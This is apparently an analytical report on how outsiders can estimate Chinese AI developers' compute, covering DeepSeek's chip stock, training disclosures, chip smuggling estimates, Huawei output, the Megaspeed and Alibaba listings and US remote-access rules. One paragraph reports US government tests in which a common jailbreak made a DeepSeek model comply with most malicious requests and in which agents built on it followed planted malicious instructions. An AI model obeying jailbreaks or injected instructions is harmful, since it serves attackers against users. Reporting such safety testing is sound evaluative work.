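Only the H100s raise a legal question, and heise online reports that they came from the grey market. They make up a fifth of the Hopper chips in the estimate but about two-fifths of the computing power. Whether banned chips reached DeepSeek is a separate dispute, and the evidence comes mostly from officials and unnamed sources. Without any H100s, DeepSeek would still have Hopper chips equivalent to 14,500 H100s under the estimate, about seven times the V3 cluster.

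Patel and colleagues publish little evidence for their estimate. They refer readers to SemiAnalysis's paid model of chip supply, and the evidence they mention is indirect. Nvidia had made over a million H20s in nine months, and DeepSeek had advertised access to tens of thousands of chips in its job postings. They put total server spending at about $1.6 billion. That is roughly nine times what High-Flyer had spent on its data centres by mid-2022, and a great deal for a hedge fund that managed about $8 billion for its clients. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

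DeepSeek has never published its own count of its chips. Nvidia said in 2025 that, by its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that he couldn't be certain of the figure of 50,000 chips but guessed it was within a factor of two or three of what the major American laboratories had. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, which would mean twice the computing power. heise online suspects he confused the H100 with the whole Hopper generation.

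If the estimate is right, the V3 run used about 4% of the chips. Patel and colleagues point out that every large laboratory has far more chips than it uses for one training run, because it also has to test ideas and serve customers. Even if the stock was 10,000 chips, V3 would have used only a fifth of it.

A paper published in 2024 by engineers at High-Flyer and DeepSeek shows that DeepSeek had access to more chips than it used for V3. It describes a cluster they had built with the 10,000 A100s that High-Flyer bought in 2021. An A100 is rated at 312 trillion operations per second, so together these chips had about 1.5 times the rated speed of the V3 cluster. At the same efficiency, they could have done V3's pre-training in about five weeks, although the A100 can't do the 8-bit arithmetic that V3 used. The paper is better evidence than SemiAnalysis's figure of 50,000 chips, since it comes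 from the owners and they had no obvious reason to invent it.

Patel and colleagues also argued that DeepSeek had left compute figures out of its first paper on R1, the reasoning model it built on V3, because they would reveal how many chips it really had. In September 2025 the journal *Nature* published a revised version that gave the figures as 512 H800s and about 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000. DeepSeek also disclosed there that it had used A100s for preliminary experiments. If the figures are right, R1 took about 5% of the chip-hours that V3 did, and DeepSeek had little to hide. Outsiders should probably interpret gaps in technical reports more cautiously than SemiAnalysis did.

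### What newer reports disclose

DeepSeek's V3.2, described in a report published in December 2025, keeps most of V3's design. DeepSeek developed the new attention mechanism by training an existing model on less than a trillion further tokens, which by the same rule is about 6% of the original run. DeepSeek also reports that the post-training budget had grown to more than 10% of the cost of pre-training. The share for V3 was 0.2%. Estimates based on pre-training alone are therefore becoming less complete.

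In the same report, DeepSeek concedes that V3.2 knows less about the world than the leading closed models because it had "fewer total training FLOPs", and says that it plans to increase its pre-training compute. Liang Wenfeng had said in a 2024 interview that DeepSeek's problem had never been money, but the ban on advanced chips. A developer with a hidden stock of chips might say the same, so these statements are weak evidence about how many chips DeepSeek has. They are better evidence about the size of its training runs, because compute estimates support them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, which it finished in 2022. That is roughly six times as much as DeepSeek used for V3. The statements also suggest that DeepSeek would train larger models if it could.

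DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the accompanying report, gives 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens for the larger version, V4-Pro. That implies about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, three times V3's total but about half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. At the speed DeepSeek achieved with V3, the run would have taken 7.9 million H800 chip-hours and cost about $16 million at $2 an hour. The true figures are probably higher, because DeepSeek reports that training became unstable and that it had to return to earlier checkpoints. It also trained a set of specialist models, more than ten according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*, and then merged them into one.

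Outsiders have to estimate the chip-hours because DeepSeek no longer publishes them where a reader would expect them. The V3 report gave them in its abstract. The V4 report gives none in its abstract or introduction, and its description of the pre-training set-up lists layer counts, learning rates and batch sizes but no type of chip, number of chips or cost. DeepSeek's September report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), also omits chip-hours from its abstract, introduction and training infrastructure pages. That smaller model, with up to 16 billion active parameters and 45 trillion tokens, needed about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek may have learned from V3 that publishing one number leads people to dispute all the others, or it may have a mixture of chips that would cause trouble with either Washington or Beijing. Outsiders can't tell from the reports which explanation is right.

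Other developers disclose only some details, and which ones varies, as the comparison in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) shows. Baidu gives the number of chips for ERNIE 4.5 but not the hours. OpenAI gives the hours for its open-weight model gpt-oss but not the number of chips. MiniMax gives both for M1, but only for reinforcement learning, a part of post-training in which the model learns by trial and error. Moonshot names the H800 in its report on Kimi K2 but not how many it used, and Alibaba's Qwen3 report does not describe the hardware for its main training runs.

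| Model | Chips | Chip-hours | Estimated pre-training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (December 2024) | 2,048 H800s | 2.788 million | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3, largest open version (2025) | Not given | Not given | 4.8 × 10^24 |
| MiniMax-M1 (2025) | 512 H800s, one stage | 258,000, one stage | Not estimated |
| ERNIE 4.5 (2025) | 2,016 H800s | Not given | Tokens not given |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | H800s, no number | Not given | 3.0 × 10^24 |
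| gpt-oss (2025) | H100s, no number | 2.1 million | Tokens not given |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (2026) | None with training set-up | None with training set-up | 9.7 × 10^24 |

OpenAI publishes no chip-hours for its flagship models, and neither does Anthropic, so silence on this point does not single out Chinese developers.

MiniMax is the only company whose published training cost outsiders can compare with its accounts. It put the cost of reinforcement learning for M1, released in the first nine months of 2025, at $0.53 million. That is less than 0.4% of the $142.4 million it spent on cloud computing for training in those nine months. The published figure excludes M1's pre-training, but the 7.5 trillion tokens of further pre-training that MiniMax reports would have added only about $3.4 million at DeepSeek's prices and efficiency. The rest of the cloud bill presumably went on other models and experiments.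 DeepSeek's published figure of $5.576 million could be an equally small part of its total spending.

### Which chips trained V4

Much of the press coverage of V4 was about Huawei's Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. Business Today's *Can DeepSeek’s Huawei powered V4 dent Nvidia’s $5 trillion dominance?* reports that DeepSeek had for the first time optimised its flagship for Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. If DeepSeek had also trained V4 on them, American export controls would limit the company much less than most people assume, and anyone who counted only its Nvidia chips would underestimate its compute.

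DeepSeek claims less than this in its own report. It describes a technique that saves time by having chips exchange data while they compute, and says it validated the technique on both Nvidia and Ascend chips. It reports speed-ups of 1.5 to 1.73 times for general use, but these are for inference (running a finished model). It has published the code only for Nvidia chips. SemiAnalysis likewise concludes that DeepSeek designed V4 partly for inference on Ascend chips, and inference is a much easier job than pre-training.

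ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* judges that the model probably still relied on Nvidia chips. It also translates a report by the Chinese news site 36Kr, in which unnamed insiders partly blamed V4's delay on moving DeepSeek's training software from Nvidia to Huawei's Ascend chips. They described a fairly serious training failure in mid-2025 and said DeepSeek had postponed work on generating images and other media mainly because it was short of computing power and cash. DeepSeek therefore seems to have tried to train on Huawei's chips, but it is unclear how well this worked.

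Others have since post-trained the V4 models on Huawei's chips. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes adjusting all of the models' parameters on an Ascend SuperPOD, Huawei's large-scale computing system. This suggests that the hardware can handle post-training, but it does not show which chips DeepSeek used. Most likely, DeepSeek pre-trained V4 mainly on Nvidia chips and runs it partly on Huawei's.

### What open weights let outsiders test

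For many Chinese models, the best evidence is the model itself. DeepSeek offers V4.1-Flash for download under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify it. Outsiders can count its parameters and work out from its design how many it uses for each token. To estimate the computing used in training, they also need the number of training tokens, which can't be reliably recovered from the weights. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much computing Moonshot used to train Kimi K3 from its 2.8 trillion parameters alone.

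Outsiders can also test what a model can do by downloading its weights and running benchmarks that the developer didn't choose. DeepSeek claims in its report that V4.1-Flash matches closed frontier models on the vast majority of benchmarks. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, found that early third-party evidence pointed more to good value for money than to a clear lead in intelligence.

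Published weights can also help outsiders detect subsidies. Other companies can host the same model and sell access to it, so their prices give a rough idea of what it costs to run. If DeepSeek charged far less than all of them for a long time, someone would probably be covering its losses. DeepSeek's prices may also reflect a shortage of chips. Franzen reports that it charges twice as much for V4.1-Flash at peak hours, which makes sense for a company that can't serve everyone at once.

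Outsiders can also test safety behaviour. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, published tests of three DeepSeek models. When testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training), the newer version of R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models in the comparison. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. The Commerce Department also enforces the chip controls and has an interest in making Chinese models look bad, but anyone who doubts the results can download the DeepSeek models and repeat the tests.

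CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models. Open weights help outsiders find out where such answers come from. Users of DeepSeek's app have seen it write an answer on a sensitive subject and then delete it, which suggests that the app uses a filter separate from the model. The downloaded version has no such filter, so the censorship that remains in it must come from training. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on sensitive subjects. Chinese regulations require all public chatbots to follow the official line, so censorship shows that a developer obeys the law in China but not that the government runs the developer.

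Downloaded weights can't reveal models that a developer keeps to itself. Alibaba has withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max, which has over a trillion parameters, since its launch in September 2025, and ChinaTalk describes a wider move away from open releases among Chinese laboratories. Weights also contain no record of failed runs. Outsiders know about DeepSeek's failed run in mid-2025 only because people talked to 36Kr. Nor do weights show a laboratory's total compute, since the same file could come from a laboratory with 5,000 chips or one with 100,000.

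These limits matter most for anyone trying to tell whether a developer is holding back stronger models. A strong open model proves that the developer can build one at least that capable. If the developer stops releasing models, it may have stopped building them, run out of chips or decided to keep its best work private, and outsiders can't tell which from the models already published.

### Transparency and safety scores

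Two indices compare how much developers disclose. One, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about how they build their main model, what it can do and how people use it. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) quotes the index's hardware rules, under which a developer earns the point only if it discloses both the type and the number of chips for the model in question, with the number correct to one significant figure. Moonshot's "H800" for Kimi K2 would not earn the point because it gives only the type. In the December 2025 edition, the average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024, though the companies and the questions had also changed.

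The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, grades safety practices instead. For its AI Safety Index of December 2025, it collected evidence on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. Eight outside experts then assigned grades based on this evidence. The numbers in brackets are grade-point averages on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.

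| Developer | Transparency Index, out of 100 | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | C+ (2.67) |
| Google | 41 | C (2.08) |
| OpenAI | 35 | C+ (2.31) |
| DeepSeek | 32 | D (1.02) |
| Meta | 31 | D (1.10) |
| Alibaba | 26 | D− (0.98) |
| xAI | 14 | D (1.17) |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not scored | D (1.12) |

An observer could not identify the Chinese developers from transparency and safety scores alone. On transparency, the two Chinese developers fall within the American range. DeepSeek scores almost the same as OpenAI and Meta, and more than twice as high as xAI. On safety, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are well ahead of everyone else, while Meta and xAI get about the same grades as the three Chinese companies.

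A low safety grade can mean that a developer does little safety work or that it publishes little about it. The Future of Life Institute has acknowledged that its index rewards voluntary disclosure and self-regulation, which are less customary in China, where companies must register their models with the authorities and the public does not see the results. Neither DeepSeek's V4 report nor its V4.1-Flash report lists a section on safety testing in its table of contents, so outsiders can't tell from them how much safety work DeepSeek does, which dangers it tested for, or whether a bad result would have delayed the release.

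## Counting chips from supply, trade and court records

Analysts can also estimate Chinese compute without relying on what developers publish. They add up the chips that foreign makers legally sell to China, that Chinese factories produce, that smugglers bring in, and that Chinese companies rent abroad. Most of the records behind these counts don't identify the developer that uses the chips.

| Supply | Main records | How far the records usually reach |
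|---|---|---|
| Legal sales | Sellers' accounts, export licences | China as a whole |
| Domestic production | Factory capacity, supplies of parts | The chip's maker |
| Smuggling | Indictments, press investigations | The middlemen |
| Capacity rented abroad | Customs data, company registers | Sometimes a named customer |

### Legal sales

Legal sales are the easiest to count. Nvidia reports how much of its revenue comes from China, though it doesn't name its Chinese customers. Its main legal product in China was the H20, which it designed to stay within the American limits. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study mainly about smuggling, puts China's H20 imports at almost $18 billion between the chip's introduction in 2024 and April 2025, when the United States began to require a licence for it. That is about 1.5 million chips, or 220,000 H100-equivalents. The estimate of DeepSeek's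 stock includes 30,000 H20s, which would be 2% of those imports, too small a share for the sales figures to support or contradict the estimate.

Washington lifted the H20 restriction in July 2025, and the Chinese government then restricted imports of the chip. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming it would refuse licences for certain chips and began to judge each application separately. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which made this change, requires applicants to list the chips' remote users who are in China or have a Chinese parent company. Such lists could connect chips to named developers, but American law keeps licence applications confidential, so outsiders will rarely see the lists.

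### Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. It is 90% confident that the true number lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. It bases this on two estimates of the same quantity, one from chips that leave legitimate supply chains ("diversion") and one from chips on sale inside China ("resale"). Nearly every smuggled chip goes through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

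Epoch AI lists twelve cases of diversion from indictments and investigative journalism. In a typical case, a company in a third country allegedly bought servers as if for its own use and passed them on. The cases total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for almost nine-tenths of that.

| Case | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | 80,000 | 141,000 |
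| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Ten smaller cases | 27,000 | 30,000 |

Neither of the two large cases is proven. In the first, American prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro sent $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that forwarded them to China. In the indictment, they specify only $510 million of servers that arrived there, though they also allege that most of the front company's orders ended up in China. Supermicro's co-founder has pleaded not guilty (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). In the second case, the Megaspeed figure is the difference between two counts of one company's chips, and nobody has shown where the missing chips went.

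Epoch AI therefore discounts the list before scaling it up. It assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, that possibly none of Megaspeed's missing chips did, and that reports of this kind are about 80% accurate. It then divides by the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists detect, which it puts at about 25%. A simplified version, which counts three-quarters of the Supermicro chips and half of Megaspeed's, gives

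(106,000 + 55,000 + 30,000) × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000

Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of 530,000 diverted H100-equivalents, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Changing the detection rate alone can produce nearly all of that range. In the simplified version, a rate of 80% gives about 190,000 and a rate of 10% gives 1.5 million. Nobody has measured the rate for chips, so Epoch AI chose 25% partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its upper limit for the rate is 80% in the main text but 60% in a note.

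The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Selling restricted chips is not illegal in China, so sellers advertise and journalists can find them. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors and the New York Times nearly 100 online shops, though reporters spoke to only a minority of them. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers for that year, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. It raises the maximum for April to July 2025, when the H20 was unavailable and the Financial Times found over $1 billion in sales of restricted chips. It also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers and scales up the total to include the rest. The result is a median of 700,000, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

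The final figure is the average of the two estimates, and its range is narrower than that of either one. The narrower range is justified only if the estimates' errors are mostly independent. They may not be, since some of the servers reporters saw on sale could be the same ones prosecutors describe.

Two earlier estimates are lower. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated about 103,000 H100-equivalents for 2024, against Epoch AI's 159,000. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 for 2024 and 2025 together. The three estimates are closer on the number of chips than on their computing power, because Epoch AI assumes that more of the 2025 chips were from Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell generation. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's assumptions about sellers.

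Epoch AI doesn't assign any of these chips to DeepSeek, Moonshot or another developer, and court records seldom contain enough information to do so. Prosecutors have to prove that someone exported chips unlawfully, which they can do without knowing who uses them now. When journalists learn a buyer's business, it can be surprising, as with one broker's $120 million order for a maker of electrical appliances. The claims that DeepSeek and Moonshot have Blackwell chips come from officials, unnamed sources and contracts.

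Court records are still the best evidence that particular shipments took place. In a Florida case described by Gerut, prosecutors told the court that a fake property company had got 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025, and that law enforcement had stopped two further attempts. In another case, the accused allegedly tried to order 750 servers for $170 million, but a supplier's compliance checks stopped the deal. Adding up the orders in court papers would therefore count many chips that never left the seller. Investigations also take years, so few indictments for smuggling in 2026 would not yet mean that it had declined.

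### How smuggling changes China's total

The 300,000 or so H100-equivalents in known cases come to about a quarter of what China had imported legally or made itself. That implies a legal and domestic supply of around 1.2 million. Adding Epoch AI's range to it gives very different totals for the end of 2025:

| Smuggled H100-equivalents | China's total | Smuggled share |
|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 1.5 million | 19% |
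| 660,000 | 1.9 million | 35% |
| 1.6 million | 2.8 million | 57% |

The total nearly doubles from the first row to the last because of uncertainty about smuggling alone. Epoch AI puts its median of 660,000 at about 3% of the global stock, so the totals in the table would give China only 7% to 13% of the world's chips.

Epoch AI's range for the national total is too wide to help much with a single developer. SemiAnalysis estimates that DeepSeek and High-Flyer have Hopper chips equivalent to about 24,500 H100s, and the gap between the low and high ends of Epoch AI's range is more than 50 times that number. DeepSeek could have ten times as many chips as SemiAnalysis estimates, and the national estimates would not need to change.

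### Huawei's output

The domestic part of the total, mostly Huawei's Ascend chips, is also uncertain. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, put the number at 805,000, up from 507,000 in 2024, and called the lower figure "significantly off the mark". About 653,000 of the 805,000 were the 910C, which has roughly four-fifths of an H100's rated speed. Measured by rated speed, the two forecasts for 2025 differ by about 400,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than the gap between Epoch AI's low and middle estimates of all smuggling.

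Much of the disagreement is probably about a stockpile of dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. Each 910C contains two. Patel and colleagues write that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, in breach of export controls, and used them while the Chinese manufacturer SMIC built up its own production. Counting only SMIC's production would therefore underestimate Huawei's output. Both forecasters also had some interest in the answer, since Kessler was defending the controls his agency enforces and Patel and colleagues were arguing for tighter ones.

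They expected output to fall sharply in 2026 because China would run short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. They estimated that China had acquired 13 million stacks from abroad, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, and would use them up by about the end of 2025. The Chinese memory maker CXMT could supply about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 chips. Bloomberg, citing unnamed people, reported in the same month that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026. Huawei also announced that its next Ascend chips would use memory of its own design, which could make the forecast based on CXMT too low.

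These forecasts are over a year old, and little evidence has appeared since. Zhipu claimed in August 2026 to run its models on more than 100,000 domestic chips, which fits the higher forecast better. If all of them were new Ascends, Zhipu alone would have taken at least a third of the year's output under the lower forecast. But some of the chips may be older or come from another maker. Production figures also cannot show who has the chips, because Huawei does not publish a list of its customers.

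### What satellite images and power data show

Satellite images of a data centre show its size, construction progress, and often its cooling units and electrical substation. Epoch AI has used such images, together with building permits, to estimate the power of large American sites. Estimating computing capacity from power is less certain because it depends on the chips inside. The table assumes that a site can draw 100 megawatts, that the servers run at their rated power, and that cooling and other equipment add 20%.

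| Chips inside | Number of chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei 910C | 57,000 | 45,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 65,000 | 65,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 47,000 | 106,000 |

Two buildings that look the same from above could therefore differ more than twofold in computing power. Some are also largely empty. Chinese news outlets reported early in 2025 that as much as 80% of the country's newly built AI computing capacity was idle, after local governments and inexperienced investors rushed to build.

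National electricity figures are even less useful for counting chips. The International Energy Agency estimated that China's data centres used about a quarter of the 415 terawatt-hours that data centres consumed worldwide in 2024, an average of about 12 gigawatts. If China's 1.9 million H100-equivalents were all H100s running at full power, they would need about 3 gigawatts. The difference between Epoch AI's lowest and highest estimates of smuggling would be about 2 gigawatts, spread over many buildings used mostly for ordinary cloud computing.

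Outsiders have learned more about Chinese sites from paper records than from images. In July 2025 Bloomberg used investment approvals, tenders and company filings to find plans for about three dozen data centres in the deserts of western China, which would together use more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips. Bloomberg could not establish that the builders had the chips. American officials told Bloomberg they believed about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips were in China in total. Epoch AI's estimate is 169,000 for 2024 alone, so either the officials missed most of the smuggling or Epoch AI's model overestimates it.

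The company that owns a data centre may not be the one using its chips. Alibaba publishes the locations of its cloud regions, which include Zhangjiakou, north-west of Beijing, and Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia, so observers can link some large sites to it. But Alibaba rents computing to others, including MiniMax, and a customer in Shanghai can train a model at one of these sites. Outsiders would need the operator's contracts or usage records to know whose model the chips were training.

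### Megaspeed and Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary

The same problem arises abroad, although foreign registers and customs records can sometimes identify the customer. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, grew out of the overseas arm of a Chinese games company in 2023. It then bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, more than any other buyer in South-East Asia, according to Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling*, which cites Bloomberg's analysis of trade records.

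By November 2025 Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference accounts for the 50,000 missing chips in Epoch AI's table. Those chips could have gone to China, or they could have been in storage, in transit or at a site Nvidia had not checked.

American authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. They asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments reported in *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). American and Singaporean officials also inspected a site and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive at the time.

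On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies, including Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, to the Entity List. The rule cites a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips to unauthorised users. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the rule does not say any diversion took place. A committee of government departments decides on such listings and doesn't have to prove anything in court.

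Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips. Megaspeed also denies wrongdoing. Hindustan Times reports that it is unclear which findings led to Apex's listing.

The listing's timing is poor evidence that investigators had found something new. Ten days earlier, the Treasury Secretary had complained on television that Megaspeed was still not on the list, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*. The company was also in the news because of a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive, whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. The Chinese government calls that accusation groundless.

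The link between Apex and Alibaba is much better documented than any diversion. The Straits Times' *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* traces Apex's ownership through a Cayman Islands company to Alibaba Group, and Alibaba doesn't dispute this in its statement. Singapore's company records show that Apex and Megaspeed signed a service agreement in January 2024. That June, Apex made a prepayment of up to nearly $474 million, and Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary pledged equipment to Apex as security. Customs records show that Megaspeed first imported Nvidia servers that month.

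$474 million would buy about 14,000 chips at the average price Megaspeed paid, roughly $34,000 per chip including its share of the server cost. A person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that Apex had paid about $4.2 billion to Megaspeed and other companies. If most of that went to Megaspeed, Alibaba paid in advance for most of the hardware. Such advance payments might explain how Megaspeed, a new company, could afford purchases worth more than a thousand times the cash it held in its first year.

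Renting chips in this way was common in Asia, and companies generally treated it as legal. Epoch AI counts only chips that physically entered China, so its estimates miss these rented chips and are a poor guide to how much compute Chinese companies can use. If Alibaba rented half of the 86,000 chips that Nvidia catalogued, and each was at least as powerful as an H100, it had more computing power from this one supplier than SemiAnalysis attributes to DeepSeek and High-Flyer combined. The public records do not show Alibaba's share or what it used the chips for.

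The listing may reduce that supply. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, objected that the listing omits a footnote that usually extends such bans to foreign-made goods, and nearly all of Nvidia's AI chips come from Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* concludes that a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made, so the gap mainly affects weaker chips and networking equipment. Malaysia's trade ministry could have more effect on the servers already in place, because it said it would advise the country's data centres not to provide space or services to the seven companies.

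### The November 2026 rule on remote access

A week before the listing, on 16 November, the Commerce Department released a rule aimed at rented computing in general. Since October 2023, exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips to any country if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. The wording left it unclear whether this included chips that a foreign data centre owned and a Chinese company only rented. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that such renting was generally permitted. The department now maintains that the 2023 rule always prohibited it, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Companies that once saw their rental contracts as ordinary business therefore have a new reason not to disclose them.

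The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It applies to data centres anywhere in the world and looks at the customer's headquarters, or those of its ultimate parent company. A Singapore subsidiary such as Apex therefore counts as Chinese. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give such a customer access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its rated speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 this is

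989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

so the threshold is equivalent to about 758 H100s, close to the 750 that TechCrunch calculated, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the efficiency DeepSeek reported for V3, that many H800s would have needed about five months for the model's pre-training. The threshold applies to one data centre or a group of linked ones, so it does not limit how much computing a Chinese developer can rent in total.

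For outside observers, the customer checks may matter more than the threshold, because the resulting records should often name the developer, which customs data and indictments rarely do. Exporters are expected to obtain and keep records of how a data centre checks its customers, including whether Chinese companies directly or indirectly own or control them, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data centre refuses to provide the information, the exporter is presumed to know of a prohibited use (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). The rule also covers indirect customers, for instance when an intermediary trains a model for a Chinese company.

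The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with American headquarters are exempt there, but their shipments must be reported every month. Malaysia's trade minister has said that Malaysian data centres will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Comparing imports with power use would make it easier to notice chips that were recorded as imported but were not drawing any power.

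The new records will have gaps. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which products an online shop displays. Alibaba could therefore rent many chips for this purpose without a licence, and an inspector would have to check what the chips were doing. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Their applications will go to the Commerce Department, and the public will probably learn their contents only through court cases, congressional inquiries or leaks.

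## Accusations by officials and unnamed sources

The trade and court records behind estimates of China's chip supply seldom show which developer ends up with the chips. American officials and unnamed sources do name developers, mainly DeepSeek and Moonshot, but have published very little of their evidence.

### DeepSeek and restricted Nvidia chips

In April 2025 the US Congress's bipartisan House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published *DeepSeek Unmasked*. The report accused DeepSeek of sending Americans' data to China, censoring answers to suit the Party, copying American models and using tens of thousands of Nvidia chips that China could no longer legally buy. The number of chips was SemiAnalysis's estimate, and the report adds no independent support for it. Most of those chips were legal when Nvidia sold them. Nvidia replied that it follows the US government's instructions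 on what it can sell and where.

The committee also asked Nvidia for records, which were more informative. In January 2026 its chairman, John Moolenaar, wrote that the documents showed Nvidia's engineers helping DeepSeek to train its models more efficiently. One document repeated the figure of 2.788 million H800 chip-hours for V3. Nvidia's staff may have copied it from DeepSeek's paper, but Moolenaar reported nothing in the records that contradicted it, though he had good reason to publicise a contradiction.

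A senior State Department official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to obtain advanced chips illegally through shell companies in South-East Asia. That year, a committee of government departments approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List. The Commerce Department then held back the listing to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026), a Reuters report that cites unnamed people. The approval suggests that several departments took the case against DeepSeek seriously. But it is weak evidence for the chip accusation, because the State Department official had also accused the company of helping the Chinese military, which could justify a listing by itself.

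In December 2025 The Information, an American technology news site, cited six people with knowledge of the matter in reporting that DeepSeek was developing its next model with several thousand of Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. The sources said buyers installed servers in countries where the chips were legal, waited for inspectors to approve the sites, then took the servers apart and shipped the pieces to China. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such "phantom data centers" and called the idea "farfetched", but promised to follow up any tip. Readers can't tell whether each source saw something different, which would make six sources much stronger evidence than one.

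In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official wouldn't say how the government got this information. The official also predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical traces of American chips before the release, which makes the accusation hard to test, because the absence of traces wouldn't count against it. DeepSeek released V4 two months later, and its report doesn't identify the chips used for pre-training.

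The claim is at least physically plausible. A B200, one of the Blackwell chips, has about 2.3 times the rated speed of an H100. If DeepSeek had 4,000 of them and used them as efficiently as it used its H800s for V3, V4-Pro's pre-training would have taken

9.7 × 10^24 ÷ (4,000 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.35) ≈ 3.1 million seconds

or about five weeks. However, 4,000 B200s would add only a little more than a third to SemiAnalysis's estimate of DeepSeek's total computing power. The allegation therefore matters more for whether export controls work than for how much compute DeepSeek has. As of early December 2026, the public case for it still consisted of what unnamed people had told reporters.

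### The White House accusation against Moonshot

On 22 July 2026, six days after the release of Kimi K3, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. He said the company had built an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. He also said Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell product, and had accessed other GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to The Tribune's *Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3*.

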